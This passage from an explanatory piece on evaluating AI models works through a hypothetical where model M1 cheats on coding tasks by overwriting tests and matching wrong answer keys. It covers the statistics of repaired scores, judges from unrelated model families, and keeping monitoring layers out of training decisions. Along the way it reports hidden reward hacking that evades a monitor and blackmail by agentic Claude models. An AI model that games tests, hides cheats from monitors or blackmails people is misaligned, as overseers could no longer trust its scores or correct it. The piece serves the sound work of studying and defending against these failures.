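| Run both models again with locked tests | 56.0% | 58.0% | +2.0 |
| Correct the answer keys | 54.8% | 59.4% | +4.6 |

In the rerun, M1 honestly solves ten of the tasks it had cheated on, so its score rises from 55% to 56%. People then check the answer keys and find that 40 are wrong. M1 had matched the wrong key on 24 of those tasks but has the right answer on 12, so it loses credit for 12 tasks. M2 had matched the wrong key on 8 and has the right answer on 22, so it gains 14. M2 originally appeared to score two points below M1, but now scores 4.6 points above it.

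That gain is also uncertain. Suppose M2 solves 120 tasks that M1 fails, and M1 solves 74 that M2 fails. If $b$ and $c$ are those two counts and $n$ is the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{194-2.1}}{1000} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1.9 to 7.3 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be quite small.

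The correction also changes M1's gain over its predecessor. If the predecessor scored 50% on the original test and still does on the repaired one, M1's gain falls from the published 10 points to 4.8, and the next model's published 2-point loss becomes a 4.6-point gain.

### Checked items and unrelated judges

Checking every answer key is expensive, so the company could keep a smaller, fixed set of items that people have checked and run each new model on it. If neither the items nor the answer keys change, a change in score can't come from a revised test. But scores on a smaller set are less precise. With 200 tasks instead of 1,000, and the same rates of success and failure, the margin of error in the example grows from about 2.7 points to 6.1, which is larger than the gain. The set also has to stay private, and it becomes less useful as models approach perfect scores.

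For open-ended answers, the company can use judges from unrelated model families. A judge from the same family as M1 and M2 may favour both. Part of that bias may cancel when it compares the two, but not when it compares M2 with a competitor's model. M1 is a worse choice of judge, since it could favour its own old answers over M2's.

Unrelated judges can still share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. The company can test the judges on answers people have already compared. It can also publish each judge's result separately, because an average would hide when one judge prefers M2 and another prefers M1.

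### Keeping one layer out of training decisions

A repaired test can become misleading again if the company keeps using it to choose between training methods. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of M2 that are all equally good, and the test has a random error of 1.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average. M1's rerun score isn't picked from several in this way, so M2 appears to have improved when it hasn't.

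Gaming makes this worse because hidden cheats can improve the visible score. Ward and colleagues worked out which of their Countdown models a developer would choose if the developer saw only the proxy reward and the cheats the monitor could catch. With the GRAFT models left out, the choice was a model trained with a penalty, which cheated in 28% of its attempts.

Anthropic describes guarding against this by separating its alignment checks into three layers. The outer layer includes monitoring during training, audits of the finished model, and monitoring of the model in use. Anthropic doesn't train against these checks or repeatedly adjust a fix until they pass. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it and uses that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the outer checks nor the test. Fixing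 blackmail by Claude models acting as agents took several months and used data very different from the test.

For M2, the outer layer could be a private set of coding tasks with locked tests. If that set shows M2 overwriting tests, the company would write a separate evaluation of overwriting to compare remedies, and train on a different collection of tasks. It would then return to the private set once to check whether the remedy worked.

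The outer layer's findings still influence training indirectly, because Anthropic acts on them, so the separation is never complete. If the company reuses its private tasks after every attempted fix, the tasks gradually become part of the selection process. It then needs a new private set and has to run M1 on that set too.
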